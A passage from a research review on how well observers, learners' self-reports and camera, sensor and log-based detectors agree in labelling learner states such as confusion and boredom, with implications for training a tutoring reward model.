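| 60-second clips | 0.39 | 0.39 |
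| 10-second clips | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Still images | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Ten-second clips still come out ahead, but the still images are now barely better than the minute-long clips.

Labellers can also use context from outside the ten seconds. In *When Human Coders (and Machines) Disagree on the Meaning of Facial Affect*, Hoque, el Kaliouby and Picard (2009) used recordings of people working with AutoTutor. They describe agreement among learners, peers and trained judges as high when the judges see the entire 30-minute video. That seems generous, since Graesser and colleagues found low agreement for the same kinds of judges at most moments. More usefully, Hoque and colleagues found that agreement among coders dropped when they removed the context.

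These results are compatible because a labeller can watch more of a session than the label covers. An observer labelling the ten seconds after a tutor's question, for example, could also watch the few minutes before it. Whitehill and colleagues ruled this out by cutting sessions into ten-second clips and shuffling them.

### Confusion is harder to agree on than being on task

In the study by Aslan and colleagues, five experts labelled seven hours of video of five students. They first labelled valence (positive or negative feeling) and arousal (how activated the student seemed), and a week later they labelled the students as Satisfied, Confused or Bored. Agreement between the experts (alpha) was 0.602 for arousal, 0.495 for valence and 0.437 for the three states.

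The researchers merged low and medium arousal for their analysis, and high arousal made up less than about 1.2% of the data. If they computed the arousal alpha of 0.602 on the merged labels, two experts would have agreed on about 99% of moments, nearly always because neither saw high arousal. When one expert marked high arousal, another would have agreed about 60% of the time.

For the three states, Aslan and colleagues published the average counts for all pairs of experts. Converted into percentages, they show what a second expert said when the first had chosen a given label:

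| First expert said | Second said Satisfied | Second said Bored | Second said Confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 68% | 13% | 18% |
| Bored | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| Confused | 43% | 6% | 50% |

When one expert labelled a moment Confused, another agreed only half the time. Chance agreement would be about 23%, the share of moments the average expert labelled Confused, so the experts did better than chance, but not by much. Treating each state as a yes-or-no question gives a kappa of about 0.49 for boredom and 0.35 for confusion.

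The experts rarely mistook confusion for boredom. They mostly disagreed about whether the student was having any difficulty, because the Satisfied label also covered neutral states. One expert may label a slight frown as confusion while another uses that label only for stronger signs. If the experts differ consistently in this way, some of their disagreement isn't random, but averaged counts can't show whether the differences are consistent.

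Suppose a developer used one expert's labels to penalise a tutor for each turn followed by confusion. About half of those turns would not have been penalised under another expert's labels. In most of those cases, the second expert would have labelled the learner as satisfied.

Observers agree much better about behaviour than about affect. For the heart-patient dataset, Abedi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.84 for behaviour, 0.57 for affect, and 0.81 for the combined label of Engaged or Not-Engaged. Agreement on behaviour was higher partly because annotators working from silent video can see whether someone is on task more directly than they can see how that person feels, and partly because they had fewer behaviour categories to choose from.

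All three figures include "Not-Visible" as a state, which probably raises agreement because annotators can hardly disagree about whether a patient is in the picture. A developer can also learn almost nothing about confusion from the affect figure, because only 38 of the 10,956 ten-second samples were labeled Confused/Frustrated, while 94% were labeled Calm/Satisfied. The annotators could have disagreed about all 38 without changing the overall figure much.

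For affect, Abedi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.57 but a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, of 0.71. The two measures should be almost identical when every rater labels every moment and the categories have no order. Unbalanced ratings can lower alpha, as *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, but they would lower Fleiss' kappa too. Perhaps the researchers used a version of alpha that treats the states as points on a scale. On both measures, agreement was lower for affect than for behaviour, which scored above 0.82 on each.

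Other recent datasets offer less to go on. The creators of *DIPSER*, for example, report no agreement coefficient at all.

### When judges may report more than one state

In most of these studies, observers must assign each moment to one category. Gutica and Conati instead let two judges report every state they saw, from a list of twelve plus neutral. The researchers recorded 15 students aged 11 or 12 playing a mathematics game, and the judges watched the videos in 1,082 intervals of 20 seconds.

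To compare their results with earlier work, the researchers then kept only one state per judge for each interval. They chose a state the judges shared if there was one, and otherwise the two states that people would most easily mix up. This gave a kappa of 0.676, similar to the best earlier results.

The rule is very lenient because it counts an interval as agreement if the judges had at least one state in common. According to the published table, this happened in about 80% of intervals, but the judges' full lists matched in only 20.8%. Their agreement on how many states an interval contained was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.011).

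Much of the overlap could also be due to chance. One judge reported engaged concentration in 83.9% of intervals and the other in 74.4%, so if they had assigned it at random at those rates, both would have listed it in 62% of intervals. Using 62% as the chance level, instead of the 39% implied by the single states the researchers picked, would lower kappa from 0.676 to about 0.47. Chance overlap on other common states, such as confidence, would lower kappa further.

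*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap for emotion in text. Two annotators labelled 1,677 sentences and agreed on the main emotion 42% of the time, or 62% when any shared label counted as agreement.

The judges of the mathematics game also differed in consistent ways. One, an experienced educator, reported frustration in 8.1% of intervals and disappointment or displeasure in 12%. The other, a graduate student without teaching experience, reported them in 1.6% and 0.3%, but saw confidence twice as often. Gutica and Conati suggest that the educator was better at spotting difficulty, but the data would look the same if the educator had been too quick to see it. The choice of judge would matter for a reward model, because a tutor scored by the graduate student's labels would almost never lose reward for frustrating a learner.

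Both judges reported confusion or hesitancy in 26% of intervals, but not always the same ones. In 34 intervals, the educator's state was confusion and the graduate student's was engaged concentration, even after the researchers had chosen the states to favour matches.

Agreement also depended heavily on the student. Kappa was 0.8 or higher for five of the 15 students, but only 0.30 for one and 0.39 for another. Some children show their feelings less clearly than others, so a reward model would get noisier labels from those children's conversations.

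### Training and practice

Training labellers can reduce disagreement that comes from inexperience. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) had 20 people rate engagement in videos of computer games, and found that trained annotators were more reliable than the best untrained crowd workers. Graesser and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their trained judges, who agreed with each other far better than peers agreed with anyone. But each peer judged only one session, while the trained judges did all 28, so some of the advantage may have come from practice. No two peers judged the same learner, so the study also didn't measure how well peers agree with each other.

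Another approach is to refine the procedure between rounds of labelling. *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), a study outside education, trained annotators to identify psychological defence mechanisms, such as denial, in the messages of people seeking support. Over four rounds of ten conversations, agreement (kappa) went from 0.50 to 0.43, then to 0.64 and 0.67. The drop came after the researchers simplified the procedure.

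In the full annotation of 2,336 messages, agreement between two trained annotators was 0.64, so the improvement mostly lasted. However, they worked with suggestions from an automated system. If both accepted the same suggestion, they would agree without having judged the message independently.

Two observers who discuss their disagreements may get better at recognizing confusion, or they may only settle on a shared rule for interpreting frowns. D'Mello (2016), in *On the Influence of an Iterative Affect Annotation Approach*, examined how repeated rounds of annotation affected observers' agreement with each other and with the learner. If the rounds improved only observers' agreement with each other, a shared rule would be the likelier explanation.

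### What to expect for a tutor's turns

Comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies, because the students, the raters and the measure are more likely to stay the same:

| What differs | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How visible the state is (Graesser and colleagues) | 0.71 at chosen moments | 0.31 at fixed stops |
| Levels compared (Whitehill and colleagues) | 0.96 for level 1 against level 4 | 0.56 for all four |
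| Length of clip (Whitehill and colleagues) | 0.68 for 10 seconds | 0.39 for 60 seconds |
| What observers judge (Abedi and colleagues) | 0.84 for behaviour | 0.57 for affect |

A developer who wants a confusion label for every tutor turn can choose a short clip, but most of the other conditions make agreement harder. Observers have to label the moments set by the tutor's turns, many of those moments show no obvious emotion, and confusion is harder to judge than whether a learner is on task. A kappa of 0.3 to 0.4 seems realistic for a single trained observer, in line with the 0.31 at AutoTutor's fixed stops and the 0.35 for confusion among the five experts.

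Using several observers per moment would help. If two observers' labels correlate at r, a standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k observers:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For a yes-or-no label, kappa is close to the correlation between two observers' labels (r) when both use the label about equally often. With r = 0.35, the average of five observers' labels has a reliability of about 0.73, and reaching 0.9 would take about 17 observers. Having 17 people label each of thousands of tutor turns would be expensive. With the same total number of labels, a developer could instead cover more turns with fewer labels each, and training the reward model on them could average out some of the noise.

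The formula assumes that observers' errors are unrelated. Five experts trained on the same definitions may all read a quiet, confused student as satisfied. If they do, adding a sixth would make the average more stable but no more accurate.

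## When the learner and the observer disagree

Porayska-Pomsta, Mavrikis and colleagues argue in *Knowledge Elicitation Methods for Affect Modelling in Education* that checking whether observers are right about a learner requires a different kind of measure, not just another observer. The obvious candidate is the learner's own report. In the AutoTutor recordings, learners' judgments of their own states matched other people's only slightly more often than chance.

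When a learner's report and an observer's label disagree, either could be wrong. The observer has to infer the feeling from the learner's face, posture and screen, while the learner has to notice the feeling, find a word for it and be willing to admit it. Researchers can have a second observer code the same twenty seconds and use kappa to measure how well the observers agree, but self-report has no equivalent measure because nobody else can report what the learner felt.

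### Two sets of labels from one game

*Says Who?* (2024) describes one of the few studies with both self-reports and observer labels for the same students. The 124 middle-school students played Crystal Island, a microbiology game, during two days of science lessons. Players investigate a disease outbreak at a research station by questioning characters, reading, and testing objects for viruses and bacteria.

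Two certified BROMP observers recorded 1,716 affect codes, about 14 per student. They never coded the same student at the same time, so the study has no measure of how well they agreed. Meanwhile, a character in the game texted the students to ask how they felt, and they picked one of six states on a virtual phone. Students made 547 self-reports, 520 when the game prompted them at a milestone and 27 unprompted.

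To compare the two sources, the researchers trained one set of detectors on the observers' codes and another on the self-reports. Both sets used features from the same game logs. The researchers then ran both on 15,964 twenty-second clips and correlated the outputs:

| State (observers' term / students' term) | Observers' codes | Students' reports | Correlation between detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
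| Engaged concentration / focused | 82.2% | 28.9% | 0.20 |
| Boredom / bored | 4.7% | 31.7% | 0.09 |
| Confusion / confused | 6.6% | 13.4% | 0.01 |
| Frustration / frustrated | 5.1% | 7.6% | 0.16 |
| Delight / happy | 1.3% | 16.8% | 0.24 |
| (no code) / nervous | – | 1.5% | – |

The students' percentages come from 463 reports, and the researchers don't explain what happened to the other 84.

Observers saw students concentrating more than four-fifths of the time, while the students' most common answer was "bored". Some students may have chosen "happy" when an observer would have coded engaged concentration. But combining the two positive states still gives a total of 84% for the observers and 46% for the students.

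The two confusion detectors' scores were practically unrelated. High confusion scores from the self-report detector tended to coincide with high concentration scores from the observer-based detectors (a correlation of 0.20), and high self-report boredom scores with high observer-based confusion scores (0.17).

In the first of these pairings, both labels could be right. A learner working out why the 7 in the bracket has to change could be both confused and absorbed, and report being confused while looking absorbed to an observer. Neither the observers nor the students could choose two states at once, so the forms may have caused some of the disagreement.

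### How much the numbers can show

Students reported their feelings at milestones, when they had just finished something and may have been in a lull, whereas the observers went round the class in a fixed order. Both sets of percentages could be right, but only if boredom was nearly seven times as common at milestones as in the lesson overall. The researchers note that earlier studies also found more boredom in self-reports than in classroom observations. Timing probably explains some of the gap but not all of it.

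The correlation of 0.01 for confusion is harder to interpret because both detectors were weak, with an AUC of 0.67. At the base rates in this study, and assuming that scores follow bell curves, such a detector correlates at only about 0.15 to 0.2 with the labels it predicts. If students and observers had meant exactly the same thing by confusion, and the two detectors had made unrelated errors, their outputs would still have correlated at only about 0.03, which is hardly different from 0.01.

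Both detectors used the same logs, so their errors were probably related, which should raise the expected correlation by an unknown amount. Two detectors trained on separate halves of the observers' codes would provide a useful benchmark. If they were also nearly uncorrelated, the correlation of 0.01 would not be evidence that students and observers mean different things by confusion.

The researchers also found little overlap between the log features that the two sets of detectors used. They take this as a sign that students and observers respond to different signals, but this evidence seems weak because, for confusion, the features also differed between two detectors that were both trained on the observers' codes. The second of these was trained on a subset of the codes, chosen to match the base rates in the self-reports. One detector used features about testing hypotheses and filling in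 worksheets, and the other used features about reading and conversations.

Another disadvantage of the self-report detectors is that they were trained almost entirely on milestones but then applied to all the clips in between. The highest correlation in the table, 0.24 for delight, comes from a detector trained on only 23 observed cases. I therefore put more weight on the gap in percentages than on any of the correlations.

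### Is one of them wrong?

On one view, a disagreement this large means that at least one source is wrong. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues set out the principle behind this view, convergent validity, which is that different measures of the same thing should correlate strongly. Researchers who want a single correct label then have to choose a gold standard, and they don't all choose the same one.

Some researchers favor the learner's own report. *SetEasy* (2026), a system that predicts classroom engagement from sensors, uses students' answers to a questionnaire about their last class as its ground truth. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* describes self-report as the most direct measure of feelings and facial expressions as unsuitable for inferring them.

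Other researchers use the observer's label. *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark* (2025) used 29 annotators to label videos of students and kept only the 2,649 clips with consistent labels. Agreement among annotators doesn't show whether the 136 students would have accepted those labels. Outside observers are also the most common source of labels overall. The systematic review *Automatic engagement estimation in smart education/learning settings* found that they had labelled 20 public engagement datasets, or 43% of the total.

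Wixon, Allessio and colleagues (2015) write in *La Mort du Chercheur* that there is no clear gold standard, but they see a possible argument for observers. A student who reports a feeling must first interpret it, and the researcher must then interpret the student's word. An expression the student makes without thinking doesn't depend on the student's interpretation, so it might be the more valid sign.

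*Says Who?* argues that the learner's and observer's labels don't have to agree. It draws on a theory that an emotion is a collection of signals, some internal and some visible, which people learn to name. The student knows about their own motivation and past experience with the subject, while the observer may notice a reaction that the student hasn't yet thought about. Both labels could therefore be correct even when they differ. For example, a stuck student who doubts their own ability may find the problem boring, while an observer sees confusion. A very interested student may notice a small confusion and show no sign of it.

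This view can explain any disagreement, so it needs a test. If both sources capture something real, each should predict something that the other misses. The study offers some evidence of this. The self-report boredom detector correlated at −0.29 with students' confidence in their ability, against −0.14 for the observer-based one, though with 122 students that difference could easily be due to chance. Only the observer-based detector was significantly related to learning gains. Clips that combined predicted self-reported confusion with predicted observed concentration were slightly more common among students who found the game interesting (a correlation of 0.18). That fits the example of the interested student, but the result is borderline.

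A developer can train a reward model without settling this dispute, but has to decide whether "confused" means that a learner looks confused or feels confused. In Crystal Island, about 7% of the labelled moments would have counted as confused under the first definition and about 13% under the second, and the two groups might have contained different kinds of moments.

### What goes wrong when learners report

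The most obvious drawback of asking learners how they feel is that it interrupts them. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues describe two studies in which learners tolerated this fairly well. In one, 20 students played an educational game with a pop-up box that asked about their emotions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average rating was 2.8 for the statement that the box interfered with playing and 2.1 for the statement that having to report their feelings bothered them.

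In the other study, 166 people answered four questions every two minutes during a 12-minute essay task. Only 5% found this very frustrating, and 65% didn't find it frustrating at all. People who reported some frustration wrote essays as good as those by people who reported none. But the questions interrupted everyone in that comparison, so it can't show whether the interruptions made the essays worse. A tutor that asked after every turn would also interrupt far more often.

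Learners also have to be aware of their state to report it. Children's understanding of emotions is crude until about the age of eight, according to Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues, and at any age a feeling must be strong enough for the learner to notice it. To report confusion, learners must also notice a gap in their own understanding. *Characterizing Questioning Patterns and Student Engagement Through Contextual Analysis* (2026) compared 579 students' survey answers with records of how they had answered polls in lectures. Their reports of how often they took part matched the records, but their sense of how often they were right didn't. Most respondents gave high ratings, which limits what the comparison can show. Still, a student who is confidently wrong has no reason to report confusion, even if an observer can see the mistakes on the screen.

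Even learners who are aware of their feelings may use the same word differently. Wixon and colleagues asked 81 seventh-graders to place stickers with emotion words on a chart. One axis ran from "sleepy" to "hyper" and the other from "bad" to "great", and the researchers converted both to scales from −3 to +3. They expected "confused" to land somewhat on the hyper side, but the average was −0.75, on the sleepy side. The standard deviation was 1.36, so students differed widely. The students were placing words in the abstract, and they might be more consistent when describing a feeling they are having. Trained observers at least have to match a trainer's use of the word before coding alone.

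Some learners notice a feeling and hide it. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues note that admitting frustration can seem like admitting a lack of ability, and that admitting boredom can seem rude to the researcher who made the software. Politeness doesn't seem to have stopped the students in Crystal Island, who told a character in the game that they were bored in nearly a third of their reports. If it did hold some of them back, the true figure was higher.

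Finally, asking about a feeling can change it. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, Kassam and Mendes (2013) had adults count backwards in sevens or thirteens from five-digit numbers. An evaluator told some of them they were doing badly, acting either annoyed and incompetent, which was meant to cause anger, or warm, which was meant to cause shame. Half the participants rated their feelings before and after the task, while the other half answered questions about their use of technology.

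In the anger group, the amount of blood the heart pumped per minute rose only about a fifth as much in people who had rated their feelings as in those who hadn't. Rating made no significant difference in the shame group. Each half of the anger group had only 17 or 18 people. The questionnaire also had 24 items, so a single tap on a tutor's screen might have a much smaller effect. Two people who watched silent videos of the participants rated those who had reported their feelings as about as angry as those who hadn't. If asking learners about their feelings changes their state in this way, an observer may not notice.

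When learners are asked also matters. In *A Methodological Framework for Capturing Cognitive-Affective States in Collaborative Learning* (Anindho, Venkatesha and Blanchard, 2025), 27 adults solved a problem in groups of three and then reported their states while watching the video. "Confused" made up 22% of the labels they volunteered and 16% of those they gave when the program prompted them. In a pilot this small, the difference could be chance, but it might also arise because people volunteer reports mainly when something stands out. The prompted reports were mostly "optimistic" and "curious". Anindho and colleagues suspect that these stood in for a neutral state, which the list didn't include.

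### What being watched changes

Observers can also affect the students they watch. BROMP observers try to limit this by wearing bland colours, avoiding eye contact and moving slowly. Liu, Gurung and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Observer Effects on Student Affect*, tested whether any effect remains. They used logs from ASSISTments, an online platform for mathematics, to compare the same middle-school students on days with and without BROMP observers:

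| State or behaviour | Students | Days without observers | Days with observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration (median) | 202 | 83% | 86% |
| Frustration (mean) | 202 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Off task (median) | 717 | 29.9% | 27.0% |
| Gaming the system (mean) | 717 | 3% | 2% |

The changes in frustration, off-task behaviour and gaming remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes at once, but the change in concentration was only marginally significant. Boredom and confusion didn't change significantly overall, although confusion fell slightly among the 67 students in urban schools.

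The affect results are partly circular. Liu and colleagues inferred affect using detectors that other researchers had trained on BROMP codes from a different dataset. They chose these detectors to keep the definition of each state the same, but the detectors had been trained only on data from students with an observer in the room. If frustration produces different log patterns when no observer is present, the detectors could misjudge affect on the unobserved days that serve as the comparison.

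The behaviour results are less exposed to this problem. The researchers counted any stretch of work containing an action longer than 80 seconds as off-task, and they detected gaming with a model built from expert knowledge. But the 80-second rule is crude, and its results correlated at only 0.46 with classroom observations in earlier work. The days may also have differed in setting, since the observed sessions took place in school computer labs and the other days may have included homework, when long pauses are more likely.

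Liu and colleagues offer two interpretations. Students may work harder when another adult is in the room, in which case the observers' codes are accurate but describe an unusually good day. Or students may only pretend to concentrate, in which case the codes are wrong. The logs don't record students' faces, so they wouldn't change if a student only looked more attentive. The shift in the logs therefore suggests that students changed what they did, though some may also have been pretending, which this method couldn't detect.

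In either case, an effect of this size can't explain much of the disagreement in Crystal Island. Observers there coded concentration 53 percentage points more often than students reported being focused, while the shift in ASSISTments was 3 points. The Crystal Island students also gave their self-reports during the lessons the observers attended. Being observed could explain the gap only if many of them looked attentive for the observers and then told the game they were bored.

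### Using both sources

Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues conclude that there is no "magic bullet" for measuring affect and recommend combining methods. Their advice depends on how the data were collected. If the learner and the observer judge the same intervals using the same options, researchers can separate agreements from disagreements and look for patterns in the disagreements. If the time scales or options differ, it may be better to model the learner's and the observer's reports separately and compare the models only in broad terms. The Crystal Island researchers had to take the second approach because their labels came from different moments.

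Recent comparisons suggest that agreement depends on which kind of engagement researchers measure. In *Facial expression recognition reveals students' engagement in online class*, Hu and Gao (2025) used software to measure how happy adult learners of Chinese looked during online lessons. Learners who looked happier reported more emotional engagement, but not more behavioural or cognitive engagement. The researchers excluded 42 of the 102 people they had recruited because those learners' cameras were off too much for the software to analyse their faces. The results may therefore not apply to students who prefer not to be seen.

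Other recent studies compare what people say they feel with what outsiders infer from their writing, which is closer to what a text tutor works with. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), people in customer-service chats labelled their own emotions, and outside annotators labelled the same messages. The average alpha between a participant and an annotator was only 0.21. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) made a similar comparison for written posts and found kappas between 0 and 0.45, depending on the emotion. Language models matched the writers' own labels better than human annotators did for most emotions, but the models' agreement with the writers was still low to fair.

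Observers' mistakes may also depend on the gender of the person they are judging. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) analysed 1,001 short descriptions of events that had made the writer feel a particular emotion. Annotators who saw the descriptions without the emotion word chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time when the writer was a man and 23.6% when the writer was a woman.

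Even careful self-reports are an imperfect target for a detector. *EduGage* (2026) used wearable sensors to predict how hard learners had found it to pay attention to the previous part of a video. The models' predictions followed the broad rise and fall of the ratings but were less reliable for exact scores. The researchers stress that their target was the learner's report of difficulty, not engagement itself, and that readers shouldn't expect predictions to match those reports perfectly.

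A stronger version of the Crystal Island study would ask students how they feel at a random sample of the moments that observers code. Students and observers would choose from the same options and could pick more than one. Observers in the original study coded confusion 6.6% of the time, so 760 paired moments would include about 50 that the observer called confused. That would be enough to estimate how often students agreed with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, or somewhat more because moments from the same student tend to be alike. Each of the 124 students would need to answer about six questions, and the game already collected between four and five answers per student.

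## What cameras, sensors, software logs and text can add

When a tutor talks to thousands of people, nobody can observe or question each learner after every turn, so researchers train a detector on a limited set of human labels and use it to label the rest. Most detectors are trained on observers' codes, and some, like half of those in the Crystal Island study, on learners' own reports. In both cases the detector learns to predict what a person would have recorded, including any mistakes.

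### Building and testing a detector

Several papers from 2015 used recordings of 137 eighth and ninth graders playing Physics Playground, a game in which players draw ramps, levers and pendulums to guide a ball to a balloon. Two certified BROMP observers coded the students in class, each monitor had a cheap webcam, and the game logged every action.

The first step is to match labels to signals in time. In *A Comparison of Video-based and Interaction-based Affect Detectors in Physics Playground*, Kai, Paquette and colleagues took the 3 to 20 seconds of video before each label. Software estimated how active 19 facial movements were, such as lowering the brow, and the researchers kept the maximum, median and spread of each. They also measured body movement by the share of pixels that changed between frames. They calculated 76 features from the game logs, including the number of objects a student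 had drawn.

Matching labels to other data can fail even when the clocks are synchronized, because BROMP observers may take up to 20 seconds to enter a code. If a student frowns at second 2 and the observer enters "confused" at second 15, a three-second window around the entry will not include the frown.

Next, the researchers fit a separate model to distinguish each state, such as confusion, from all the others. Because confusion was rare, they added copies or synthetic variants of the confused moments to the training data. They left the test data unchanged so that the results would reflect the real base rate.

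Finally, Kai and colleagues tested the detector on students it had not been trained on. They divided the students into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for every group. If the same student appeared in both the training and test data, a detector could score well by recognising a face that observers had often coded as bored. D'Mello and Kory (2015) reviewed 90 systems in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems* and found that 62% were person-dependent, meaning they were trained and tested on data from the same people.

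### What a test against human labels measures

Agreement between human observers gives a rough benchmark for a detector's AUC. If two observers call learners confused equally often, and one observer's labels are treated as a detector of the other's, the AUC is 0.5 + kappa/2. The kappa of 0.6 that BROMP trainees must reach corresponds to an AUC of 0.80, and the 0.35 for confusion among the five HELP experts corresponds to about 0.68. The comparison slightly favors software, which can rank moments by degree, while the human only answers yes or no.

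Errors in the labels can make a detector look worse than it is, because correct predictions count as wrong when the observer's label is wrong. If observers' errors are random and they use "confused" as often as learners really are confused, a kappa of 0.35 between observers implies that even a perfect detector of confusion would only reach an AUC of 0.5 + √0.35/2, or about 0.80, against one observer's labels.

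Shared errors have the opposite effect. If all observers miss confusion in learners who go quiet, a detector's test score won't drop when it misses that confusion too, and training will push the detector toward missing it.

The DAiSEE labels may contain this kind of error. Thiering and colleagues found that the most common engagement label was "high" for men and "very high" for women, and that models trained on the labels made gender-biased predictions. Either the labellers judged men and women differently or the women really were more engaged. Neither the labels nor a detector's accuracy at predicting them can show which.

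### Faces and logs in the same classroom

Kai and colleagues tested the face and the logs separately, each on the moments for which it had usable data. Bosch, Chen and colleagues, in *Accuracy vs. Availability Heuristic in Multimodal Affect Detection in the Wild*, compared them on identical moments and also combined them. The AUCs were:

| State | Share of affect codes | Face, own moments | Logs, own moments | Face, same moments | Logs, same moments | Combined, same moments |
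|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | 77.6% | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Frustration | 13.5% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Boredom | 4.3% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Confusion | 2.3% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Delight | 2.3% | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Delight was easy to detect from the face, presumably because people smile. The logs did no better than chance at detecting engaged concentration when both channels were tested on the same moments. Like human observers, both channels detected behaviour better than most emotional states. Kai and colleagues report AUCs for off-task behaviour of 0.78 from the face and 0.77 from the logs.

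For confusion, the face-based detector did better than the log-based one in one comparison and worse in the other. Neither result means much, because observers coded confusion only about 40 times. This gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.05, which is larger than either gap. The combined detector's 0.66 is uncertain for the same reason.

Even detectors with the higher figures would produce mostly false alarms. A similar face detector in *Automatic Detection of Learning-Centered Affective States in the Wild*, by Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues, reached an AUC of 0.649 for confusion. Observers would label about 23 out of 1,000 moments as confused. If the detector's scores follow bell curves and it flags the 100 moments it rates most likely to be confused, about 5 of those flags will match the observers' labels and the other 95 will not.

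Facial expressions can mislead detectors as well as human observers. In an experiment by Hoque and colleagues, described in the second Bosch paper, people smiled in 90% of cases of real frustration but in only 10% of cases of acted frustration. A detector trained on acted frustration would learn to associate frustration with not smiling.

Logs record what learners do in the software, so they can't show a state that doesn't change those actions. In Physics Playground, the confusion detector relied on how long students waited before first nudging the ball, how many objects they drew and how many levels they tried. The boredom and off-task detectors relied on the time between actions. A learner who stares at the ceiling while working out a bracket also leaves a gap in the log, which could count as evidence of confusion, boredom or off-task behaviour.

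Kai and colleagues suggest that the game made log-based detection unusually hard. Students often drew for several minutes before they learned whether their design worked, and they could fail with the right physics or succeed by trial and error. Software that marks every line of algebra would provide more evidence per minute. But because BROMP observers also look at the screen, a log-based detector may match their labels partly because the logs capture some of the same evidence, even if that evidence was misleading.

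### When the data go missing

Bosch, Chen and colleagues could use the face for 65% of the coded moments and the logs for 94%. The software couldn't track a face when students moved quickly, sat in poor light or put a hand in front of their face. Logs were missing when students weren't interacting with a level, such as while they watched an instructional video. A method that used whichever channel was available covered 98% of the moments.

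The combined detector performed much worse on some of that 98% than on the rest. Its average AUC was 0.69 when it had a face to analyze and 0.58 when it didn't, which was about a third of the time. The percentages exclude moments that the observers couldn't code, about 8% for affect.

Learners who rest their chin on a hand while thinking, or turn to ask a neighbour, are more likely to be missing from the video data than learners who sit still and face the camera. A reward model trained on the remaining data would therefore have fewer examples of some kinds of response to a tutor. Bosch, Chen and colleagues had no usable face data for almost half of the moments of delight, because their delight detector used only three seconds of video.

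### Posture, physiology and combined channels

Researchers have also used pressure-sensitive chairs, heart rate and skin conductance. In an early study by Kapoor and Picard, reviewed by Bosch, Chen and colleagues, posture was the best single signal for distinguishing high interest, low interest and taking a break. Posture alone was 82% accurate, against 52% by chance, and adding the face and game logs raised accuracy to 87%. Another system by Kapoor and colleagues added skin conductance and a pressure-sensitive mouse, and was 79% accurate at predicting when learners would report frustration, against 58% by chance.

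These sensors have to touch the learner, and they lose the signal when the learner moves. A classroom study by Arroyo and colleagues reported that sensors and logs together explained about half of the variation in self-reported frustration. But missing data left only 20 to 36 cases per model, and the researchers didn't test the models on separate data, so this figure is probably far too high.

Physiological signals seem better at measuring how activated a learner is than at identifying which state the learner is in. That is a drawback for detecting confusion, since Aslan and colleagues' experts rarely saw high activation in students they labelled confused. Heart rate could still change when the learner's face doesn't, but it would also change for reasons unrelated to the tutor.

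Combining channels usually helps, but only modestly on natural data. Across the 90 systems, D'Mello and Kory found that combinations beat the best single channel in 85% of cases, by 9.8% on average and 6.6% at the median. But more than half of the systems used acted emotions, for which the average gain was 12.7%, compared with 4.6% on natural data.

Using the AutoTutor recordings, D'Mello and Graesser combined facial movements, posture and dialogue features, which raised their detector's kappa from 0.22 to 0.29 at the fixed 20-second stops. The two trained judges had agreed with each other at 0.31 on those stops, so the detector had little room to improve. At moments the judges chose themselves, the combined detector reached only 0.39, far below the judges' 0.71. People had coded the facial movements by hand, which a developer couldn't do for every tutor turn.

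### Newer video detectors

The results described so far are from 2015 or earlier. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, but detection of learners' states has improved much less.

For *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*, Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) filmed ordinary secondary-school lessons over a month and a half and had raters label 15 students' engagement continuously. They trained neural networks on large existing datasets to recognise head position and facial expression, then used the networks' output to predict engagement. On students outside the training data, the best AUCs were 0.62 in grade 8 and 0.72 in grade 12. Features based on attention worked better than those based on emotion, which suggests that the detectors mainly learned where students were looking.

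Adding 60 seconds of labelled video of the student being assessed raised the detector's AUC by 0.084 on average. The researchers chose the seconds the detector was least certain about, to make each label as informative as possible. Such a large gain from so little data suggests that students show engagement in quite different ways. However, to use this method, a developer would need someone to label a minute of video for every new learner.

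*Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) reports 87% accuracy for confusion on DAiSEE, but an AUC of only 0.67. The AUCs for engagement, frustration and boredom were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.80. Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare state. In Physics Playground, for example, a program that never reported confusion would have been 97.7% accurate.

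Subramanya and colleagues also report 87% recall for confusion, but their detector may have found far fewer than 87% of the confused clips. Recall equals accuracy for all four states in their results, which always happens when researchers average recall over both answers, "confused" and "not confused", weighted by how common each is. The detector's AUC is close to the 0.65 from Physics Playground a decade earlier, although the students, labels and tests differ too much for a precise comparison.

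### Can a model correct the labels?

If noisy labels are holding detectors back, another model could check the labels. In *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave frames from each video clip to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. They asked it 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student often glanced away or leaned forward. The model then rated the student's engagement on a four-level scale. The researchers "accepted" the clips on which its rating matched the human label and "rejected" the others.

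On the EngageNet validation set, the model matched 485 of 1,071 labels. An ordinary video detector matched the labels on 82% of the accepted clips and 58% of the rejected ones. Vedernikov and colleagues take this as a sign that rejected labels are less reliable. But the accepted clips could be easier to classify, or both models could be responding to the same visible cues.

They also ran a more direct check, in which ten people with experience in emotion analysis labelled 50 of the clips. If the model had filtered out bad labels, these people should have agreed more with the accepted labels. They agreed slightly less:

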